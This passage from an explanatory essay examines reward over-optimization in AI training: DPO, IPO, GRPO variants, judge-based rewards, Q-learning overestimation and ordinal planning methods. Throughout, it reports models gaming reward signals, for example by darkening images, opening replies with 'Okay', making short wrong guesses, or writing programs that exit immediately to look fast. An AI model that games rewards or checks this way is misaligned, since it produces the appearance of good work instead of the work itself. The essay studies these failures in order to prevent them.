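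The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the change in the gold score, using d, the square root of the KL divergence, as the distance from the starting policy:

- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies and more training data led to better results.

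Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so if its gold score can fall as n grows, using ranks does not by itself prevent over-optimization. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. The penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early.

Some later methods do not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the formula for the best policy. Rearranging it gives

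r(y) = b × ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)) + b × ln Z.

Any policy therefore implies a reward for each answer. The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. DPO adjusts the policy directly until these implied rewards predict people's choices under the Bradley-Terry model.

If a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, DPO trains the model to multiply the odds of A over B by (p ÷ (1 − p)) to the power 1/b. This factor grows without limit as p approaches 1. Most datasets contain only one judgment of each pair, so p appears to be 1, and DPO keeps raising the odds of the preferred answer over the other, however large b is.

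Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, was meant to solve this problem. It maximizes the probability of winning a comparison instead of a reward that can grow without limit. For a single pair, it aims to multiply the odds by exp((p − ½)/b), which is finite even if everyone agrees. With b = 0.5, the targets are:

| Share of people who prefer A | DPO's multiplier for the odds of A over B | IPO's multiplier |
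|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 81 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 2.7 |
| 100% | No limit | 2.7 |

The two methods use b on different scales, so a fair comparison would tune b separately for each. With b = 0.1, IPO's limit would be 148.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method that stops pushing two answers apart once the gap between them reaches a fixed margin. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, varied the strength of the penalty, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. With all three methods, quality could rise and then fall as the models moved further from their starting point, often before a model had seen all of its training data once. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO.

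IPO limits the gap between two answers in the training data. A model can widen that gap by making both answers less likely, as long as the worse one falls further. The lost probability then goes to answers nobody has compared, and the limit does not control which ones.

### When the scores in a group are almost equal

Much recent training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and each output gets

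advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that dividing by the standard deviation causes reward hacking in image generators. Suppose four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If they had scored 0.800, 0.801, 0.802 and 0.803, their advantages would be the same. Scores tend to bunch like this when the images are similar. The tiny differences may be noise or a quirk of the reward model, but they affect training as much as the large differences in the first group.

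*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in AI agents that plan trips or write research reports. In one example from the training runs, a judge scored each output in a group several times. The scores for a single output varied about as much as the scores for different outputs.

Both papers propose replacing scores with a measure of relative standing. Wang and colleagues use the share of the other images in the group that an image beats. Zhang and colleagues hold a tournament and use

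reward = 1 − rank ÷ (N − 1),

where N is the number of outputs and the best output has rank 0. Four outputs get rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, however close they are in quality.

But ranking alone does not solve the problem with the division. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, these four rewards also become advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. When the outputs in a group are equally good, noise still determines which get the highest and lowest advantages. The differences between the scores shrink along with the standard deviation, so the size of the update does not grow in proportion to 1 ÷ standard deviation, although Wang and colleagues write that it does.

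A more direct remedy is to leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO does. Li and colleagues describe this existing variant of GRPO. Without the division, the group with scores between 0.800 and 0.803 would have only 1/200 of the influence of the other group.

Ranks change the spacing between advantages. If one image in a group of eight scores far above the other seven, which are tied, its advantage under ordinary GRPO is 2.65, however large the gap. With ranks, the best of eight always gets 1.53. Ordinary GRPO therefore already limits a single outlier's influence within a group, and ranks lower that limit.

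The division also raises the cap on how far training can change a probability. With ranks in groups of eight, the best and worst advantages are about 3.06 apart, whereas the original rewards were 1 apart. With b = 0.5, this raises the cap from a factor of about 7 to a factor of about 450.

### Separating the reward from the judge

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, with several reward models. When they used the scores of two of these models, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. With HPSv2, the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed after about 160 training steps. With UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark.

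Their method used a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which compares images in pairs, so an improvement could come from the judge or from the use of win rates. To separate the two, they also converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates by checking which image in each pair scored higher.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
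| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| The same scores, converted into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

UniGenBench and GenEval test whether an image matches its prompt. The full method beats score-based training by 5.84 points on UniGenBench and 3.25 points on GenEval. The conversion accounts for 0.70 and 0.85 of those points, respectively, and the rest came with the new judge. That judge compares images in pairs, but it also reasons before it answers, so the experiment does not show how much of its contribution comes from the pairwise comparison.

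On reward hacking, however, Wang and colleagues report that converting scores to win rates was enough on its own to greatly reduce the drift toward dark images, and they conclude that relative rewards are the main stabilizing factor. Both runs used the same reward model, so the form of the reward does seem to matter. Since GRPO standardizes both scores and win rates, a likely explanation is that the conversion changes the spacing between rewards, so an unusually dark image no longer gets extra credit for an unusually high score.

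However, the evidence for this effect is mainly sample images. The model trained on scores did better than the original model on all three measures in the table, so none of them reflects the harm visible in the pictures. Wang and colleagues also evaluated their own method, partly on a benchmark they had built. Measuring brightness throughout training, or having people compare the images blind, would be a stronger test.

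They also tested the effect of mistakes by the pairwise judge. When they reversed 10 percent of its verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the score-based methods. Random reversals do not consistently favor any kind of image, so this test provides little evidence about the effect of a judge's lasting preference for a certain style.

### Tournaments for AI agents

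Comparing every pair in a group of 16 outputs takes 120 comparisons. ArenaRL reduces this to 30. It first compares each output with one that the model produces without random sampling, then uses the results to seed a knockout tournament. In a test with groups of eight, the model trained with the knockout had a win rate of 32.5 percent, against 32.9 percent for the model trained by comparing every pair, and the knockout used 14 comparisons instead of 28. Training with only the comparisons against that first output gave a win rate of 27.8 percent.

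ArenaRL's judge scores two outputs together, once in each order, and the output with the higher total advances. ArenaRL therefore trains on ranks, but those ranks come from the judge's estimates of value.

Zhang and colleagues tested ArenaRL on travel planning with an 8-billion-parameter model. After initial training on examples, the model's plans beat those from stronger commercial models 16.4 percent of the time. Further training with ordinary GRPO left that rate unchanged, while ArenaRL raised it to 41.8 percent with groups of 16. On writing tasks, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 points and GRPO 73.6.

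Several things other than ranks could explain the gap. ArenaRL's judge sees an agent's reasoning and tool use, whereas the judge in the GRPO run sees only the final answer. Qwen3-Max judged outputs during training and was also one of the two models that evaluated the results. Zhang and colleagues tested their own method, although they report that the AI evaluators agreed with people 73.9 percent of the time.

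On research reports, ArenaRL had a win rate of 64.3 percent and GRPO 25.2 percent, but these figures include only valid answers. Much of ArenaRL's advantage on this task was that its model gave valid answers more often. It did so 99 percent of the time, while the model trained with GRPO did so only 17 percent of the time, often because it ran out of room. Before reinforcement learning, the model had given valid answers 32 percent of the time, so GRPO made this problem worse.

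*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same group, helps narrow down the causes. It compared several methods on the travel task, using the same base model and the same judge. The number of judgments is for eight groups of 16 outputs.

| Method | What the judge sees | Reward | Judgments | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One final answer | Score | 128 | 16.4% |
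| Pref-GRPO | Two final answers | Win rate | 960 | 32.2% |
| ArenaRL | Two answers with reasoning | Rank | 240 | 35.9% |
| ArenaFlow | Two answers with reasoning | Rank, plus credit for important steps | 248 | 55.4% |

Pref-GRPO doubled GRPO's win rate even though its judge received only final answers, so a large gain doesn't require access to the reasoning. But Pref-GRPO used 7.5 times as many judgments and about 13 times as much text. A fairer comparison would have the scoring judge evaluate each answer seven or eight times and average the results to reduce noise. A second test would convert those scores into ranks, as Wang and colleagues did with images. Without these two tests, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from ranks and how much from more careful judging.

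ArenaRL's figure is lower here than in the earlier paper because this time ArenaRL, like ArenaFlow, started without the initial training on examples. The other two methods had that training.

ArenaFlow uses the same formula as ArenaRL to turn ranks into rewards, so ranks cannot explain its lead of almost 20 points. Its judge also identifies the steps that helped an output win and writes down strategies that the agent can reuse. The win rate fell from 55.4 percent to 48.6 percent without the extra credit for those steps, and to 41.2 percent without the stored strategies.

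Changing the judge used in training also affected the win rate, which rose to 59.6 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Qwen3-Max and to 56.8 percent when GPT-5 did. The evaluators were still Qwen3-Max and an older Claude model, so the GPT-5 result suggests that ArenaFlow's gain does not depend on training with a judge that is also an evaluator. However, the developers ran these tests themselves, and AI judges may share preferences that people do not have.

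### Whether the harm is prevented or delayed

A reward model that learns from comparisons can still produce unbounded scores. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues studied this kind of model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026). They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to act as a counselor or to write short stories, and checked its quality on separate benchmarks. The reward model for counseling had learned from clinical psychologists' judgments.

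The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but quality peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60 percent of the counseling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". The model's reasoning also changed, although the reward model did not score it. In the writing task, the share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum where the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 percent.

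Baldo and colleagues had left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so reward hacking does not require the amplification that Wang and colleagues blame, at least in language models. A habit like starting replies with "Okay" also doesn't look like the result of one enormous error. If the reward model consistently gives higher scores to such replies, they will also rank higher, so training on ranks will favor them too.

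Their method, Dynalize, changes what the reward favors. Every five steps, a second language model examines a sample of outputs and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can then add a new penalty, such as one for opening with "Okay", and a judge checks every later output for that habit. The reward becomes

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalized habits in the output.

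The method drops a penalty when the habit no longer appears in the sampled outputs.

| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised peak quality and reduced the later decline, but quality still fell somewhat in both tasks. The runs are too short to show whether the decline would continue. The method can also respond only to habits that have already appeared.

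These results also come from the method's developers, some of whom had helped create the counseling benchmark. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the counseling replies in the main results. But the pattern was similar with a different judge, Kimi K3. Quality fell from 3.85 to 3.54 without penalties and from 4.13 to 4.06 with them.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They retrained it with about 15,000 added pairs in which the better reply avoided the known habits. Its accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, going from 78.48 to 78.61 percent. The language model then developed mostly different habits that exploited the reward model's errors, and the quality of its replies again rose and then fell.

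Li and colleagues show that capped rewards can lead to the same rise and fall. Each reward in their experiments was worth at most one point. Adding a secondary reward for brevity still led to short, wrong guesses, and adding one for speed led some models to write programs that exited immediately.

They explain this with a model of a policy that chooses between guessing, careful work and doing neither. In one calculation, an answer earns one point for being correct and one for being short. A guess is always short and is correct 10 percent of the time, so guessing earns 1.10 points on average. Careful work is correct 91 percent of the time and short 10 percent of the time, so it earns 1.01. The policy starts by working carefully 45 percent of the time and guessing only 5 percent. Training first favors careful work, because it is much better than doing neither, but the policy eventually guesses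 almost all the time. This happens with or without the division by the standard deviation.

Their calculation has no penalty for leaving the starting policy. With b = 0.1, the exponential formula would multiply the odds of guessing over careful work by exp(0.09/0.1), or about 2.5, and careful work would still be nearly four times as common as guessing. With b = 0.01, guessing would be about 900 times as common. A cap on the reward therefore keeps an overrated behavior from becoming dominant only if the penalty is strong enough for that error, and a strong penalty also limits what the model can learn from a correct reward.

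In the experiments, giving less weight to the secondary reward delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Li and colleagues had more success with a rule that gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. A short wrong answer then earns no more than a long wrong one, so guessing no longer ranks above careful work. With a 4-billion-parameter model, at least one of four attempts was correct 58 percent of the time under this rule, compared with 22 percent when they simply added the rewards. Answers under the rule were also 44 percent shorter than those of a model trained only to be correct.

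## Planning, stopping and checking without absolute values

The commenter claimed that a comparison-only system would act exactly as a value-estimating system does. For a single choice, this is true if both systems have the same evidence and weigh it the same way. But an estimate often has other uses, such as planning earlier steps, setting a budget or checking whether a forecast was right.

### Overestimates that spread to earlier decisions

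Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a method for learning a sequence of decisions by trial and error. It keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation, or state, counting all the rewards that will follow if the later actions are the best available. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken toward

reward received + γ × highest estimated value of any action in the next state,

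where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Because of the optimizer's curse, the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, and so is this target. The target then raises the estimate for the earlier action. If that action now has the highest estimate in its own state, the error spreads to the actions before it.

Suppose the couple in the hotel example has to choose a town before choosing a hotel. The first town has ten hotels, all truly worth 8.0, and the second has a single hotel worth 8.5. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate in the first town averages 9.5, while the estimate for the second town's hotel averages 8.5. A program that rates each town by its highest estimate picks the first town about four times in five, and each time the couple gets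 a hotel worth half a point less.

The overestimate changes the decision because it affects only one town. If the second town also had ten hotels, each worth 8.5, both towns would look about 1.5 points too good, and the comparison between them would be right on average. If the program were told that the ten hotels in the first town were alike, it could also avoid the overestimate by averaging their estimates instead of taking the highest.

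Comparing hotels without estimating their values does not prevent the mistake. A program that runs a knockout among all eleven hotels, using the same noisy readings throughout, also picks the first town about four times in five. New evidence helps. If the program picks a finalist in the first town from one set of reviews and then compares it with the second town's only hotel using another set, it chooses the second town 64 percent of the time.

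Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, blamed this effect for many failures of Q-learning. They calculated that if n actions are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, a single update overestimates by an average of

γ × ε × (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1).

They also worked out how accurate the estimates must be when the only reward is one point for reaching a goal. In their worst case, with five actions in each state and a goal 60 steps away, they expect Q-learning to fail if ε is above 0.0094, whatever the discount factor. The limit is this low because a state 60 steps from the goal is worth only slightly less than one 59 steps away, so a small overestimate can make the farther state rank higher. In one of their experiments with a simulated robot, some learned values exceeded the correct ones by 10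 or more, although no reward was larger than 1.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) applied data splitting to Q-learning, using one set of data to choose an action and the other to estimate its value. This double estimator is unbiased for the chosen action's value, but it tends to underestimate the best action's value because the chosen action is not always the best. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 1, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The higher of the two estimates averages 1.20. The double estimator averages 0.76, which is below the best action's value by 0.24, the average regret of the choice.

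Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette. The player can make any of 170 one-dollar bets, each of which loses at least 5 cents on average, or walk away with nothing, which is the best choice. After 100,000 trials, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67, so a player who followed its estimates would never walk away. When the learning rate, the weight given to each new result, shrank more slowly, the estimates were still about $9.60. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

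The error lasted so long because each bet returned the player to the same table, so with γ at 0.95, each new target included 95 percent of the next bet's inflated value. If the nth result gets a weight of 1/n and all the bets start with the same error, more than half of that error remains after 100,000 trials, even if no new errors arise.

Better decisions do not always come with more accurate estimates. In a small maze, double Q-learning made much better decisions than ordinary Q-learning, although its estimate for the starting state was about as inaccurate.

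### What happened with neural networks

DeepMind's DQN combined Q-learning with a neural network and learned to play Atari games from screen images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compared DQN's estimates with the rewards it went on to earn and found overestimation in all 49 games tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its estimates rose sharply, but in Pong it played optimally despite a slight overestimate.

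Their remedy, Double DQN, chooses the next action with the current network and evaluates it with an older copy of the same network. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100, the median score rose from 93.5 to 114.7.

An older copy shares many of the current network's errors, so this separation is incomplete. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of estimates in one network and used each set to evaluate the other's choices. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47. Two separate networks reduced overestimation further, often to the point of underestimation, but played somewhat worse than the version with shared layers. Sharing layers seems to help the network learn, even though it makes the errors more alike.

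Other current methods common in robot control, such as TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, use the lower of two estimates. Thrun and Schwartz had suggested relying more on rewards received and less on estimates of later ones. GRPO, the method for training language models described earlier, goes further. It compares the rewards of finished outputs and never takes the highest estimated value of a next action, so this feedback does not occur, although the reward can still be wrong.

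### Searching a game tree with ranks

Some planning methods need only a ranking of the outcomes. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which AlphaGo used to play Go, looks ahead by simulating many games. Each simulation follows promising moves to a new position, continues from there with random moves, and records the final result for every move along the path. The search runs more simulations of moves that have better average results or that it has rarely tried.

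When a search averages over possible results, its choice can depend on the numbers assigned to them, even if their order stays the same. Suppose a character in a video game can stand still, which is worth 0.5, or jump over a gap. The jump succeeds 70 percent of the time, and otherwise the character dies. Success is worth 0.6. If death is worth 0, jumping averages 0.42 and the search chooses to stand still. If death is worth 0.3, jumping averages 0.51 and the search chooses to jump.

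*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) replaces the average with a Borda score, the chance that a random result of one move beats a random result of another. This method always jumps because jumping turns out better 70 percent of the time. It can also be more cautious than averaging. In one of the paper's examples, one action has results of 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and another has 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The Borda score favors the second action, which wins two-thirds of the comparisons, even though the first has the higher average.

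A move's Borda score depends on the other moves available in that position, so a move that scores 0.9 in one position isn't necessarily better than a move that scores 0.6 in another. The search can still plan ahead because it passes back the results of simulated games, not these scores. Ordinary MCTS also passes back results, rather than the highest estimate as Q-learning does. Comparing the two search methods therefore tests ranks against averages, but doesn't test whether ranks fix Q-learning's overestimation.

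Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in a longer version of *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested ordinal MCTS on seven video games with four limits on the amount of simulation. Across these 28 cases, its average rank among five methods was 1.6, compared with 2.5 for ordinary MCTS and 2.6 for YOLOBOT, a program that had won several competitions. The advantage over ordinary MCTS was statistically significant. However, ordinary MCTS used one particular conversion of wins, losses and points into numbers, and the researchers say a different conversion would probably improve its results.

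The comparison with YOLOBOT is also uneven because of the optimizer's curse. For each of the other methods, the researchers tried 36 settings in every case, played 40 games with each, and reported the best result. If all 36 settings had a true win rate of one half, the best would still appear to win about two-thirds of its games. YOLOBOT had only one setting, so its result was not inflated in this way. The comparison between the ordinal method and ordinary MCTS is fairer because both had the same number of settings.

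Using ranks also takes more computation. Updating a Borda score took 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average. *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019) reports that the computation grows with the number of distinct results, and proposes grouping similar results, with finer groups in the parts of the tree that matter most.

A more serious limitation is that the ordinal rule ignores how bad the worst results are. Joppen and Fürnkranz point out that it would accept a treatment that cures 51 percent of patients and kills the other 49 percent. They propose a version that compares treatments by deaths first and considers other benefits only among treatments without significantly more deaths. In a simulation with 500 patients, this version caused fewer than 5 deaths at its better settings, while the other methods caused about 40 or more at their best. But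 because this version makes avoiding deaths a strict priority, it gives no way to decide how large a benefit would justify a very small risk.

### Deciding when to stop

Someone who sees options one at a time has to decide when to stop looking. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one immediately. The employer wants the best candidate, but can only compare each one with those already interviewed.

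A good rule is to reject the first candidates automatically, then hire the first one who is better than all of them. If the employer rejects a fraction x of a large field in this way, the chance of success follows in three steps:

1. The best candidate is equally likely to appear at any point t in the sequence, where t runs from 0 to 1.
2. If t is later than x, the employer reaches the best candidate only if the best of the earlier ones was in the rejected group. The chance of this is x/t.
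3. Averaging over all values of t gives x × ln(1/x).

The chance of success is highest when x is 1/e, or about 37 percent, and that highest chance is also about 37 percent. With a hundred candidates, the employer should reject the first 37.

John Gilbert and Frederick Mosteller showed in 1966 that the chance of hiring the best candidate rises to about 58 percent if the employer sees each candidate's value and knows the distribution of values. The employer then no longer has to reject an outstanding early candidate automatically, and hires the best candidate so far if that person's value is high enough given how many candidates remain.

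With two candidates, knowing the first one's value raises the employer's chance of hiring the better one from 50 to 75 percent. Without that value, the employer has no reason to accept or reject the first candidate. An employer who knows it can hire the first candidate if they are above the median and otherwise wait for the second. A candidate at the 90th percentile, for example, is better than the next one 90 percent of the time. The 75 percent is the average over all possible values.

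Here the employer also learns each candidate's position in a distribution, which is still a kind of rank. A comparison-only system could estimate that position by comparing each candidate with many past candidates from the same population. The difference between 37 and 58 percent therefore measures the benefit of having a reference group, and a system can have one without knowing how good any candidate is.

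The size of the differences between options matters when looking at another one costs money. Suppose the options' values follow a normal distribution, the searcher can go back to an earlier option, and the best so far is one standard deviation above the mean. Looking at one more option will improve the result by 0.083 standard deviations on average. If a standard deviation is worth $100, another look is worth $8.33, so it makes sense to pay $5 for it. If a standard deviation is worth $10, another look is worth only 83 cents, so it doesn't. The order of the options is the same in both cases, so the searcher cannot decide when to stop from the order alone.

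Evaluating the same options further raises the same question. In the example of a hundred options, noise caused an average regret of 0.73 standard deviations, so removing all the noise would be worth that much on average. If a standard deviation is worth $1 million, a $50,000 analysis that did this would be a bargain. If it is worth $10,000, the analysis would save only $7,300. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggested concentrating extra evaluation on the options that look best. A ranking is enough to follow that advice, but not to decide how much to spend on the extra evaluation.

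### Deciding how much to spend

People can use a comparison-only system to decide whether to act at all if "do nothing" is one of the options. If booking the Harbor beats staying at home, the couple should go, but they can't learn from that comparison whether the trip is worth $100 or $1,000. Similarly, the two systems on the commenter's shop shelf may pick the same stocks, but an investor also has to decide how much money to put into them.

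The couple can use the system to put a price on going to the Harbor by including the cost in the options. They could ask whether going to the Harbor and paying $500 is better than staying at home, then adjust the price until the answer changes, as with the gambles earlier. This works only if U also accounts for what else the couple could do with the money.

But the resulting price is an estimate of value, so the optimizer's curse applies again. If the couple found a break-even price for every hotel and picked the one with the highest price, they would probably overestimate what the trip was worth.

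Using overestimates to set a budget can be expensive. Suppose that acting on one of the hundred options costs 3. A system that takes its estimates at face value will usually buy the top option, because the highest estimate averages 3.55. That option's true value averages only 1.77, so a buyer who paid every time would lose 1.23 on average. With the correct prior, the system would rank the options the same way but halve its estimates, so it would buy only if the highest original estimate was above 6, which would happen about one time in a thousand. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* made the related point that people who expect the shortfall can budget for it.

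### Checking forecasts against outcomes

People can compare a stated estimate with what happens. If the posterior means are right, pleasant and unpleasant surprises cancel out over many decisions. If outcomes repeatedly fall short of the estimates, that suggests the system uses noisy estimates without adjusting them, has the wrong prior or relies on a bad model.

The analyst who thought the hundred options varied twice as much as they did was disappointed by 1.06 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.73. Over ten such decisions, the average disappointment would have a standard error of only 0.23, so the mistake would be obvious if the outcomes revealed the options' true values. In the example with treatment levels, one trial would expose the false benefit.

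Van Hasselt and colleagues used this kind of check when they compared DQN's estimates with its later rewards. The comparison pointed to the remedy because it showed that the estimates were too high. The game scores alone would have shown only that DQN played some games badly.

A lack of disappointment does not show that the choices are good. Halving the estimates removed the average disappointment but not the regret. A system that chose at random could also avoid disappointment on average by correctly forecasting an average result.

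A system that only compares options makes no such forecast. If it recommends the Harbor and the Harbor turns out to be worth 8.4, we can't tell whether the recommendation was right, because nobody knows how the rejected hotel would have turned out. A bad model could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, even if every choice turned out badly, because all the alternatives might have been worse.

People can still audit such a system by testing it on pairs of options whose outcomes they know but it doesn't, taken from old cases or from experiments that try both options. In the example of a hundred options, a system that ranks the readings as well as possible is right about 75 percent of the time on random pairs, but only about 60 percent of the time on the top two. A system may therefore score low on top pairs only because they are hard to tell apart, and a high score on random pairs is weak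 evidence that it makes the most important choices well. If the system also reports its confidence, auditors can check whether the verdicts it gives with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time.

Neither check reveals an error in U if U is also used to judge the outcomes. The booking program may forecast a rating of 8.9 for the Orchard, and thousands of later guests may give it an average of 8.9. The measured disappointment is then zero, and an audit will confirm that the Orchard scores higher than the Harbor, but noise from the dance under their window will still keep the couple awake.

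To discover this kind of error, someone has to judge the outcomes by T, for example by asking the couple how well they slept. A gap between the forecast and their answer is not enough, because a gap that is the same for every hotel would not affect the choice. Asking which of two stays they preferred, and checking whether U ranks them the same way, is more informative. This comparison works equally well for both kinds of system, but it cannot reveal harm that the judges do not notice or that appears only later. It will also miss an option that U badly overrates, like the one misplaced option in a thousand, if nobody has yet chosen or audited it.
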